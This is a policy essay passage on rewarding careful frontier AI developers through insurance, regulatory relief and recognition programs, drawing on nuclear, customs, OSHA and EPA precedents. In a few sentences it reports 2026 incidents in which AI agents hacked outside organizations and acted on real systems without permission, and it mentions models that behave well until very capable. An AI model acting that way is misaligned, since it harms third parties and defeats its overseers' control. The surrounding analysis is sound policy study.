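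Some of their examples also benefit people outside the insurance contract. A thief who can't tell which cars have a hidden Lojack tracker may avoid stealing any of them, so each tracker also protects other owners. An insurer that covers many of those owners has a reason to pay for the trackers. American car insurers also fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new models and publishes ratings.

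Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that such successes are uncommon. In their view, most of what insurers do to control risk merely limits the moral hazard that insurance creates, so it should not count as an improvement. Competition also discourages investment in safety. If an insurer spends money making a customer safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer the customer a lower premium the following year.

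The disagreement is partly about what insurance should be compared with. A sprinkler discount makes an insured factory safer than it would be with a flat premium, but Abraham and Schwarcz want to know whether it is safer than it would be with no insurance. Viscusi and Moore's estimate for workers' compensation suggests that insurance can improve safety even by that standard. But workers' compensation has advantages that most other insurance lacks, including compulsory cover, liability without fault, frequent injuries and shared data on claims. Abraham and Schwarcz also accept that specialized insurers can reduce losses effectively. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven ways that liability insurers influence customers, including pricing, contract terms, loss prevention services and research, so an insurer whose pricing does little for safety can still improve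 it in other ways.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

When the US government wanted companies to build nuclear reactors, catastrophes were rare and there was almost no loss data. Utilities were reluctant to build without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, concentrated liability on them, and promised government money for damages above the insured amount. Private insurers formed a joint pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to provide the insurance.

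Today the pool insures each site for about $500 million. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about any further losses.

The first layer does reward safety. The pool's engineers inspect each plant, and the pool adds a surcharge to the premium if the result is poor. Trout reports that these ratings broadly agree with the federal regulator's assessments. A 1981 study found that the premiums implied one serious accident for every 400 years of reactor operation. That turned out to be much closer to the actual rate than a government report's earlier estimate of one in every 20,000 years.

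But the surcharges are probably too small to change how a company runs a reactor. If a reactor has one accident every 400 years, a $500 million policy has an expected cost of $1.25 million a year, so even a 20% surcharge would add only about $250,000 a year. Insurers' inspections and their power to refuse cover probably mattered more, though they did not prevent the partial meltdown in 1979 at Three Mile Island, a plant the pool insured.

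The second layer does not reward individual plants for safety, because operators pay only after an accident and a careful operator owes as much per reactor as a careless one. This arrangement gives every operator a stake in its competitors' safety, but operators did not organize to police one another until after Three Mile Island. They then formed a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, that uses safety inspections by the industry's own institute to help set premiums.

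An AI version of the second layer would also have far fewer contributors. The United States has more than 90 reactors but perhaps six frontier developers, so each developer would have to promise about $2.6 billion to match the nuclear fund.

### Insuring frontier developers

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers whether insurance would make frontier developers safer. It estimates that even the largest companies can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, usually by combining several policies. Trout expected that developers would take too many risks because they are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they might owe, but he found that this was not the main problem. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all absorb a $20 billion loss. Several start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain cases when he wrote in 2025. Anthropic's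 revenue has since grown several times over, which should make it easier to raise money after an accident.

Trout thinks that the race for customers and free riding on rivals' safety work distort developers' choices more. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. An outside insurer does not share developers' hopes of winning the race, and it would make them pay each year for the risk of a disaster they might otherwise ignore.

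The $20 billion limit is still a serious weakness. Weil's hypothetical accident that kills a million people would cause $1 trillion in damages, fifty times the limit, but it would cost the insurer no more than a $20 billion accident, so the insurer would have no direct financial reason to prevent the larger disaster in particular. Trout responds that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also make the largest ones less likely. That seems plausible for the theft of a dangerous model, where the same security protects against smaller and larger catastrophes, but less so for a model that behaves well until it is very capable.

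Developers may also expect the government to rescue them after an accident. The government could bail them out directly, pay for the emergency response, compensate victims or offer favorable loans, all of which would shift part of the cost to taxpayers. The companies responsible for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill seem to have received little such help, though they relied on the government's emergency services. Officials may be more generous to an industry they consider essential to national security. Insurance can replace some of this help, as it does in nuclear power, where insurers stand ready to send claims staff and make immediate payments after an accident.

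Trout's solution is to require only the few companies at the frontier to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, including attacks with biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. They could not use a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns to insure itself. Google and Microsoft already have captives, and a premium that Google pays to its own subsidiary gives it no new reason to be careful.

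He would prefer the developers to form a mutual, which could borrow their engineers, fund shared research and return any surplus to its members. If they refused, the government could make commercial insurers cover them at higher prices through a joint pool like the nuclear industry's.

A mutual also has risks. Members would have to show their safety problems to an organization that their rivals partly control, and they might agree to be lenient with one another. As Trout acknowledges, an insurer with a monopoly may prefer low industry standards under negligence law, because courts often judge a company by what its competitors do. Higher standards would make every member easier to sue. Strict liability would remove that motive, so the case for a mutual depends partly on a change in the law.

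Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that any insurer could assess these risks well enough. Insurers lack data on AI incidents and have few people who can inspect a model, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. Trout replies that an insurer can cheaply test an AI system by attacking it, whereas nobody could test a nuclear reactor that way. He also argues that even crude premiums would help, because charging more as a developer grows or gains users discourages reckless expansion.

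That second argument supports a tax on scale more than a reward for safety. If the premium depends only on revenue, a developer that runs the $100 million safety program pays as much as one that doesn't. Judging by cyber insurance, Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right that individual discounts would be weak at first. Requiring developers to pass a demanding security test before getting any cover could still help, provided that they had to buy cover and could not find a less strict insurer.

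### The AI insurance market in 2026

Today's market mainly serves businesses that use AI. Insurers, brokers and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a July report on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Ordinary cyber and liability policies still cover most of the risk from agents without mentioning or pricing it, which insurers call "silent coverage". Insurers may be underestimating this risk. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

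Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Specialist start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and established insurers including Munich Re and Chubb, are trying to provide the missing cover. As of 2025, their products covered only small and medium accidents. Frontier developers have had much more trouble getting insured. Trout wrote in January that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover because insurers were reluctant to insure against multibillion-dollar lawsuits, even over harms far smaller than a catastrophe.

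Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. Insurers normally rely on most customers not making a claim in a given year. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a model provider's failure. That is prudent for insurers, but it leaves out the failures that frontier developers are best placed to prevent. A bank might then pay a lower premium for supervising its AI agents, while the company that trained the underlying model would see no benefit from making it safer.

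The report says individual businesses could have cover worth billions by 2030 if insurers share data and develop common standards. For the worst risks, including biological weapons and loss of control over AI, it suggests institutions with government support, such as a mutual insurer for developers. Trout works for AIUC, which led the report and would benefit from a larger market, but did not fund his earlier research.

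### What the government would have to do

Requiring developers to buy insurance would create demand for it, but the requirement alone could make matters worse. A low limit with many exclusions would let developers comply without insuring the risks that matter. If the required limit were higher than any insurer was willing to cover, development would stop, or insurers would offer policies that paid out very little. The government would therefore have to set the amount of cover, the risks covered and the insurers' minimum financial strength together.

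The government might also have to cover losses above what private insurers will cover. After the September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism, and construction projects stalled because banks would not lend without insurance. The government then backed terrorism insurance at subsidized prices. If it covered AI losses for free, developers would have less incentive to prevent the largest accidents. Trout suggests charging developers a premium that reflects their risk and spending the money on safety. An official would then have to set the premium with as little data as a private insurer has, and would have less to lose from a mistake.

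Better data would help under any of these plans. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and an anonymous, voluntary database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modeled on NASA's aviation system. They also want financial regulators to commission studies of possible AI catastrophes and to encourage insurers to end silent coverage by a fixed date. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that better data is needed, although they expect much less from insurance. They point out that American officials largely left the private sector to collect cyber data for two decades, and that insurers still could not tell which safeguards worked best.

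## Faster approval and lighter regulation for firms with good safety records

Regulators can reward a careful developer with lighter requirements, much as insurers can with lower premiums. Regulatory relief takes four main forms. A sandbox lets a company test a product in real conditions, under supervision, while the regulator relaxes some of the usual rules. Fast-track approval shortens the wait or reduces the evidence a trusted company must submit. A company with a good record may get fewer inspections. Under a presumption of compliance, officials assume that a company obeys the law if it follows an approved standard.

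### Relief is worth only what the rule would have cost

Faster approval can be worth as much to a drug company as an earlier opening is to a data center's owner, but American AI developers don't need approval to release a model. President Trump's order of June 2026 set up only voluntary reviews, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), so the government has no required approval to speed up for careful developers. If safety reporting rules cost a developer $10 million a year, waiving all of them would close one seventh of the $70 million incentive gap in the earlier example.

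Stricter regulation would give the government more to offer. If developers faced a mandatory three-month review before release, the government could promise audited developers an answer in one month. But creating a pointless rule just to waive it would be wasteful, and waiving a useful rule exposes the public to whatever the rule prevented. The best checks to waive are those the regulator already expects a company to pass, because inspectors can then spend their time on riskier companies.

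### Britain's financial sandbox

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, for companies with new financial products. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) used differences in when companies entered to estimate the sandbox's effects. After entry, companies raised 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence that the benefits extended beyond the participants.

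These are sensible measures, since helping start-ups raise money is a main purpose of sandboxes, but they don't show whether customers lost less money or received better advice. Investors may simply have treated admission as a sign of quality. The regulator admitted companies largely because their ideas were new and might benefit consumers, so they had not earned the relief with a safety record.

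### The FDA's attempt to certify companies instead of products

In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began its Software Precertification pilot, in which staff assessed how a company developed medical software, including how it tracked defects, handled complaints and protected its systems. A company that did well would get a shorter review for each new product, and perhaps no review for some low-risk ones.

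FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) gives mostly legal reasons for ending the experiment. The agency kept it to nine companies because collecting the same information from ten or more would have required approval from the White House budget office. It could use only one approval route, for which few products qualified, and it could not make participants provide information beyond what was already legally required. Any special conditions it set for a participant's product would also have applied to similar products from companies outside the pilot. The FDA concluded that it needed a new law.

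A new law would not have solved every problem. The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products, and that these checks were especially valuable for high-risk and novel products. Its reviewers also had trouble using the appraisals. Brief summaries raised more questions than they answered, and the results were too vague to support decisions because the agency had not set its criteria in advance.

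The FDA still thought that appraising a company could shorten reviews of its products, since a company often uses the same development practices for many of them. For AI, a regulator could check a developer's security and incident response once instead of before every release. Frontier models are novel and potentially high-risk, so the regulator would still have to test each one.

### Fewer inspections for trusted importers

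US customs has offered lighter inspections for much longer. Its Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT) began in November 2001 and had almost 11,000 members in August 2025. Members accounted for more than half of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023. A company that meets minimum security standards gets a lower risk score, so its shipments are less likely to be inspected, and it can use faster lanes at some ports and border crossings. The top of the program's three tiers is for companies that exceed the minimum, so members have some reason to keep improving.

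Customs has often given these benefits without good evidence that members deserved them. In 2005 GAO found that officials had not validated the security plans of the vast majority of companies receiving benefits (Buxbaum, *Audits, hearings raise doubts about benefits of C-TPAT, CSI*). GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017) also found that Customs had probably relied on faulty data since 2012 and could not tell how much members were benefiting. Customs had fixed the problem by 2019.

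A later audit, GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026), found that 480 members, about 4% of the total, were involved in roughly 2,200 security incidents from fiscal year 2020 through 2024. These made up about 1% of all incidents in the cargo supply chain, a small share for companies that handle so much trade. That share may be weak evidence of the program's effect, because careful companies are more likely to join, and inspectors open fewer of members' containers and so find less contraband in them. The data also left out incidents that members reported themselves or that field offices identified.

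Customs rarely investigated the incidents it did record. Its guidance called for a full analysis of every incident involving a member, but staff completed only 35 analyses. They took no action against one air carrier after a drug seizure in September 2021, and the carrier was involved in 37 more incidents before customs suspended it in October 2023. Customs reinstated the carrier in April 2024. By the end of September, the carrier had been involved in another 76 incidents, including one on the day of its reinstatement.

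A member that keeps its privileges after dozens of incidents has little reason to spend money preventing the next one. Customs also took until 2020 to update the original 2001 standards, although the law has required a yearly review since 2006. If an AI program updated its standards that slowly, its rules for today's agents would predate chatbots.

### AI sandboxes in Europe and the United States

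The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, where firms can test systems under official supervision. Under Article 57, officials can't fine a participant for breaking the Act if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, but it remains liable for harm. This protection from fines rewards cooperation. A participant can also use a report on its tests to speed up later approval, a benefit that depends at least partly on what the tests find.

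Few companies have had the chance to use an AI sandbox. Only Spain had a working one in August 2025, and sixteen countries had announced no plans, according to the European Parliament's research service, cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Spain's has hosted 12 high-risk systems. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act moved the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027. It also lets the EU's AI Office open its own, with priority for smaller companies, according to a European Parliament summary. The same amendment delayed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so for now a sandbox has fewer rules to relax. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported that member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all industries on December 4, 2026, but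 these are a recommendation.

Utah has made individual agreements with companies since it created an AI policy office in 2024. An applicant has to show that it has the skills and money to test its product responsibly, and a plan to limit the risks. In return, the state can reduce penalties or give the company time to fix a violation. An early agreement covered ElizaChat, a mental health chatbot for teenagers. A January 2026 agreement with Doctronic, which uses AI to renew prescriptions, came closer to making a company earn regulatory relief, because doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could work without that review. This approach suits routine decisions, where 250 cases can reveal a lot, but it doesn't suit catastrophic risks, because a regulator can't observe that many potential catastrophes before deciding whether to relax the rules.

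Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total. Applicants would have to describe the risks and how they planned to reduce them, but would not need a good safety record. Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation." The waivers could be valuable to a company selling AI for medicine or aviation, which already have many federal rules, but much less useful to a developer deciding how carefully to test a general-purpose model, because few federal rules govern that decision.

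Congress has not passed the bill. The CLARITY Act, a bill on cryptocurrency markets, included a narrower sandbox for financial companies, and civil rights, labor and consumer groups urged the Senate to remove it, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026).

### What developers get for signing the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most relevant existing program for frontier developers. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the voluntary code describes one accepted way to do so. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. Other developers have to explain how their own methods satisfy the law, for example by comparing them with the code, and may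 face more requests for information and model access.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The savings from signing are probably small for most of these companies. If not signing meant spending an extra $5 million a year answering questions, signing would close one fourteenth of the $70 million gap. The AI Office also has limited capacity to scrutinize anyone. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers began in August, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

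Signatories also had an informal grace period, in which the AI Office would treat incomplete compliance as good faith and help them catch up. That period ended on August 2, 2026, and the office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code and volunteered documents, but they still received requests after their agents hacked outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office found those documents insufficient.

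Those requests make signing less valuable to developers but are good for safety, because a signature should not protect a company after a serious incident. A developer gets the initial benefits for promising to follow the code, without having to show that its models are safe, and it can withdraw at any time. Whether it later earns those benefits depends on how well the office checks that it follows the code. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, warns that developers still partly decide for themselves what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose those decisions. She proposes a public classification that would make them visible.

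### Overriding state laws as part of a bargain

American developers may most want relief from having to follow different rules in every state. Congress could provide this by passing a federal law that preempts, or overrides, state laws on the same subject. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws on developing AI models, but not those on using them, for three years. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and could pay up to $1 million a day for violations.

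Safety groups thought this was a bad trade. Americans for Responsible Innovation president Brad Carson said the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and stop states from responding to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts." Trahan's office had said in a document accompanying the draft that the bill would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law that state attorneys general could still enforce. Congress was still debating the federal role in October, when Senator Maria Cantwell released a competing framework that includes federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

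Preemption could persuade the industry to accept new federal duties, but it would not reward any one developer for being careful. Suppose state laws cost each developer $30 million a year. If Congress overrides them, careful and careless developers each save $30 million, so the selective incentive is zero. The Farm Bureau had the same problem when it won laws that helped members and nonmembers alike. Any extra safety would have to come from the federal duties and their penalties.

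Congress could instead override state laws only for developers that have a current pass on a federal safety audit. A developer that failed would have to comply with every state's rules again. If the audit made no mistakes, a developer would gain $30 million a year by doing the safety work, which is less than half of the gap. If careful developers passed 90% of the time and careless ones 40%, the gain would be only $15 million. States would also have to keep their laws in force, or developers that failed would have no state rules to comply with.

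Another option is to renew preemption after three years only if the whole industry has a good record. Because there are about six frontier developers, they might put some pressure on each other, but each would still be tempted to leave expensive safety work to the others.

### Trusting a stronger model because weaker ones were safe

Lighter regulation for firms with good safety records makes sense if their future risks will resemble their past ones. That is a reasonable assumption for a factory that makes the same product every year, and the US workplace safety agency exempts some sites with good records from routine inspections. But an AI developer's next model may be able to do things that none of its earlier models could. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The chatbots of a few years earlier could not have done this, however carelessly their developers tested them, so the years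 without such an incident were weak evidence that developers could contain their models.

A clean record would be weak evidence that a developer is careful, even if every model carried the same risk. In the earlier example, the careless developer was ten times as likely as the careful one to cause a catastrophe, but still had a 90% chance of ten clean years. A regulator that started out thinking a developer was equally likely to be careful or careless would be only 52% confident that it was careful after ten clean years.

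Inspecting a trusted developer less often can make its safety record misleading, because the regulator will find fewer problems and the record will look better still. The regulator should therefore continue some random inspections for every developer, and judge developers by how quickly they find, report and fix small failures rather than by how few they report.

A good safety record should also reduce checks only on what carries over from one model to the next. A developer that has protected its model files well for years might need fewer security inspections, as long as it keeps the same systems. It should still redo its dangerous-capability tests for each major model. If the new model can help much more with biological weapons than the last one, the developer should face the full review, however good its record.

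## Public recognition programs at US safety and environmental agencies

US agencies have given flags and certificates to thousands of workplaces. These honors cost an agency almost nothing, but they can be valuable to a company that wants a good reputation with customers, recruits and neighbors. It is hard to tell whether the honors improved companies' conduct, because companies that apply tend to differ from the others before they join.

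### OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety rules, created its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) in 1982 to honor worksites that go beyond those rules. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) describes the entry requirements. For at least a year, a site must have had a safety system with four parts: committed managers and involved workers, hazard analysis, hazard controls, and training. It can't be facing enforcement action or have had a willful violation in the past three years, and its injury rate must be below its industry's average. Three to five OSHA staff then spend about four days at the site, sometimes with trained volunteers from existing members.

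A site that passes OSHA's review gets a flag, a listing on the agency's website and an exemption from routine inspections. OSHA still inspects it after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. Sites in the top tier, called Star, can stay indefinitely if they pass a new review every three to five years. Membership grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, when the program covered over 885,000 workers. OSHA had given each of its regions a yearly target for new members.

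### Why low injury rates are weak evidence

Arbel cites members' injury rates, about 50% below their industry averages, as a sign that the program works. OSHA officials told GAO that this was their best measure of performance. But OSHA admits only sites with below-average rates, so selection alone could produce such a gap. In an industry where half the sites have 2 injuries a year per 100 workers and half have 6, the average is 4. If OSHA admitted only sites from the safer half and changed nothing about them, members' rates would still be 50% below average.

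A site can also qualify through luck, because OSHA loosened its rule in 2008 to allow qualification on a single year's injury rate. A 40-person site with an average rate of 4 injuries per 100 workers would have 1.6 injuries a year on average, but in about half of all years it would have one or none, putting its rate below the average. In 2008, 39% of members had 100 workers or fewer. Some sites that joined after a lucky year would see their rates rise again, so comparing members before and after they joined could make even a useful program look harmful.

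The reported rates were unreliable too. GAO compared them with the rates OSHA's reviewers found on site, and they differed at 35% of the sites with available data. One site reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. Some employees said managers used the program's requirements to pressure workers not to report injuries, much as experience rating seems to lead some employers to discourage claims. Even on the reported figures, 12% of sites had at least one three-year average above their industry's. The worst had a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4.

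OSHA hired Gallup to study the effect of its Voluntary Protection Programs, but only 34% of members completed the questionnaire and nobody verified their answers. Two thirds of Gallup's 2005 report was about mentoring and outreach. GAO concluded that the findings were neither reliable nor valid.

### Members that stayed after fatal accidents

From January 2003 to August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites, or about six a year, which is not obviously high for so many workers. GAO was mainly concerned with OSHA's response. Seventeen of the 30 sites stayed in the program until their next scheduled review, including one with three separate deaths and another that kept its Star status despite seven serious violations connected with a death. Five sites went on one-year conditional status, five withdrew, and three were still waiting for investigators to finish. OSHA did not record any of these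 decisions in the program's files.

After GAO's report, the U.S. Department of Labor announced that OSHA would correct the problems and evaluate the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP). *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (Barab, 2009), a memo from OSHA's acting head, ordered regional offices to make changes. In 2012, Barab told Congress that VPP members were "the best of the best." Removal seems to have remained rare. According to *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014), by early 2013 OSHA had asked only 22 sites to leave since the program began, while 979 had left voluntarily.

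### The EPA's Performance Track

The EPA copied OSHA's idea in 2000 with the National Environmental Performance Track, which it called its flagship voluntary program. To join, a facility needed a system for managing its environmental effects, a clean recent compliance record, a plan for talking to its neighbors, two past improvements and four commitments to go beyond the law. The application was 29 pages long. The EPA accepted 783 of 1,044 applications without visiting the applicants first. When it visited 24 members in 2003, it found that 15 had substandard management systems, so it began requiring independent audits.

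Members could display the program's flag and logo, and they were a low priority for routine inspections. They could also store hazardous waste for longer and file some reports less often. The EPA estimated in 2004 that these regulatory benefits would save the average member about $1,350 a year. Members surveyed in 2006 ranked these benefits last among twelve reasons for joining.

The EPA described members as top environmental performers, but it didn't compare them with anyone else when they applied. The agency's inspector general made a rough comparison in 2007. Of 27 members with data, 22 released less toxic pollution than their industry's average, but 13 of 35 had more compliance problems than average. Only two of 30 had met all their commitments. The EPA replied that many of the commitments were deliberately ambitious and that members had met more than half of all commitments. That is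 a reasonable defense of the members, but it doesn't show that the program caused their improvements.

In December 2008 a front-page *Philadelphia Inquirer* investigation, "Green Club an EPA Charade," quoted Lisa Jackson, who was about to become head of the EPA, calling Performance Track "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value." She closed it in 2009, when it had 547 members, saying that it came from a different era. Some EPA staff had also questioned spending scarce time on benefits for so few facilities. RAND's *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track* (2010) was more favorable, finding "mixed success" and encouraging the agency to keep looking for new approaches.

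### How members differed from similar facilities

Coglianese and Nash compared five member facilities with five that had never applied. They matched each pair by industry, size, compliance history and type of community, then interviewed the environmental managers. All ten facilities had clean recent records, and nine had reduced their toxic releases. The members stood out mainly for their interest in publicity. Their managers wanted closer relationships with regulators and community groups, and their bosses supported joining. Several said joining was easy because they already did most of what the program required. Managers at the other facilities cared about following the rules and avoiding accidents but saw little point in seeking the government's praise.

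Five pairs are too few to be conclusive, but a survey with 678 responses had similar results. Applicants valued recognition as a top performer much more than other facilities did, while the two groups valued relief from inspections almost equally. Most of the facilities contacted did not respond, so the survey may overrepresent managers who like talking about their environmental work.

Recognition programs that demand more also tend to attract fewer companies. The EPA's 33/50 program, which required little more than a letter, attracted nearly 1,300 companies. Performance Track had about 550 members at its peak, and Project XL, which offered exemptions from regulations after long negotiations, drew about 50 participants. Coglianese and Nash found a similar pattern across other EPA and state programs. Agencies that offer larger rewards also impose stricter entry requirements, partly because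 they fear criticism for rewarding the wrong company. The extra requirements deter more companies than the rewards attract.

### The 33/50 program and toxic releases

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels, by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by 1995. A company could join by promising to reduce any of the chemicals by any amount, and the EPA sent it a certificate of appreciation. According to Coglianese and Nash, the agency did not check whether individual companies kept their promises. In up to 40% of cases, it could not tell from the company's letter how large a reduction the company had promised.

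Releases of the chemicals targeted by the EPA's 33/50 program fell, but researchers disagree about whether the program was responsible. In 1999 the economists Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found that participants had reduced their releases more than nonparticipants. In *Re-evaluating the success of the EPA's 33/50 program*, Vidovic and Neha Khanna later used data on which individual facilities took part and found that participation did not cause the decline at those facilities.

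The baseline made the program look better than it was, because reductions made between 1988 and 1991, before the program existed, counted toward the goal. Two of the 17 chemicals also damage the ozone layer, so companies were already phasing them out for other reasons. Participants also differed from other companies. Earlier studies reviewed by Innes and Sam (2008) found that larger firms were more likely to join, and that green marketing and potential liability were among the motives. A company worried about lawsuits might have cut its releases even without a certificate. The later result seems more convincing because it comes from the facilities that took part, but the program may have done some good that neither study could detect.

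### What a good evaluation needs

The simplest way to avoid selection bias is to choose members by lottery from qualified applicants, as Britain plans to do for its public computing time. When a lottery isn't possible, an agency can match members with similar nonmembers, as Coglianese and Nash did, and track both groups from several years before the program starts.

For example, if members' injury rate falls from 4 to 3 after they join, while the rate at similar sites falls from 4 to 3.2, at most 0.2 of the members' 1-point reduction can be credited to the program. If members were already improving faster than the other sites by the same margin before they joined, even that 0.2 can't be credited to it.

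Comparing members with nonmembers understates a program's effect if the program also leads nonmembers to improve. Nonmembers may copy members' methods, or they may act because they fear that the agency will regulate everyone if voluntary efforts disappoint. This probably wasn't a large problem for Performance Track, since 52% of the nonmembers who answered the survey had never heard of the program.

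An evaluator also needs data checked by someone other than the member. A prize makes this more important because it gives members another reason to report good numbers.

There are about six frontier AI developers, too few for a lottery or matching exercise to show much about the effects of a general safety award. A government could still measure narrower effects. For example, if winners had to publish a safety tool, the government could check how many rivals adopted it and whether it worked for them. A program for smaller companies that build products on frontier models could be large enough to evaluate with a lottery.

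### The Baldrige award's 820 to 1 return

Arbel proposes a Presidential Frontier AI Safety Medal, which the White House would award to perhaps three organizations a year. Winners would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. He models it on the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which Congress created in 1987 to improve the quality of American goods and services. The Baldrige award carries no cash prize, and NIST, the federal standards agency, runs it with private partners. By 2024 it had 127 winners, according to NIST's *Baldrige Program Impacts*.

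Arbel supports the idea with an estimate that the award program's benefits exceed its costs by 820 to 1. The figure comes from Link and Scott's *Economic Evaluation of the Baldrige Performance Excellence Program* (2011), a study of the 273 organizations that applied between 2006 and 2010. They used survey answers from 45 applicants to estimate three benefits: the money applicants saved by not having to develop similar guidance themselves, the gains to their customers, and the value of extra sales minus the cost of the resources used. They compared the total with the cost of running the program.

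This estimate has the same weakness as OSHA's injury rates. Organizations that apply for a quality award are probably better managed or more ambitious than others, and those that found the program useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. The method relies on applicants' own judgments of what they gained and has no comparison group of similar organizations outside the program. NIST reports that an earlier study by the same economists put the return at 207 to 1. That figure included benefits to the whole economy, while the later one included only the applicants' benefits and was still four times as high. Because the ratio changes so much with the method, it is a poor guide to what an AI medal would achieve.

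The first of the three benefits also has little to do with prestige. Applicants saved money because the program gave them a ready-made framework for improving their management, and they could have used it without any award. A government could get some of the same benefit by publishing good guidance on AI safety, without choosing winners.

### Medals, labels and rankings for AI

Arbel argues that prestige "cannot be reliably fabricated" because a developer can't consistently fake the technical achievements needed to top a public ranking or impress its peers. He is probably right about some achievements. If a developer publishes a method and claims that it reliably detects a certain kind of deception in AI models, other researchers can test it and would soon discover if the claim was false. His proposed leaderboard would sensibly track which organizations solve recognized safety problems first.

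An award is easy to game when the evidence behind it is weak. The EPA gave certificates to companies that had made no measurable promise, and OSHA honored sites that reported false injury rates. An AI award for the best safety culture would favor developers that are good at publicity, as the EPA's Performance Track program did. A ranking based on test scores would have the same problems as paying developers for high scores.

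The medal would also have to be very valuable to make expensive safety work worthwhile. If the $100 million program in the earlier example raised a developer's chance of a medal from 30% to 70%, the medal would have to be worth $175 million to close the $70 million gap (70 ÷ 0.4). At a 20% profit margin, a developer would need $875 million in extra sales to earn that much, or about 6% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in February 2026. A medal might attract some talented researchers, which could matter more than sales, but it still seems better suited to rewarding inexpensive contributions, such as publishing a tool that a developer already uses. If only the frontier developers competed, three medals a year would go to half of them, so the award would not be very exclusive.

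A label works best for a narrow property that outsiders can measure. The EPA's Energy Star label marks products that meet an energy efficiency standard, which a laboratory can check. An AI label could similarly certify that a product resisted a published set of attacks on a given date. Current tests fall far short of supporting a label that calls a developer "safe".

### When a recognized developer has a serious incident

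A general safety label would have been hard to enforce in 2026, when models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all broke into outside systems or acted on real ones without permission. If all three companies had held the label, the government would have had to suspend half the frontier developers or explain why such incidents didn't matter. OSHA's record suggests that officials would often leave the label in place, especially if their superiors judged them by the number of members.

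Automatically revoking recognition whenever an incident becomes known also discourages reporting. Suppose the label is worth $20 million to a developer, and an incident has a 20% chance of coming to light if the developer stays silent. Reporting then costs the developer an extra $20 million for certain, while silence costs it an extra $4 million on average, so the label makes silence $16 million more attractive relative to reporting.

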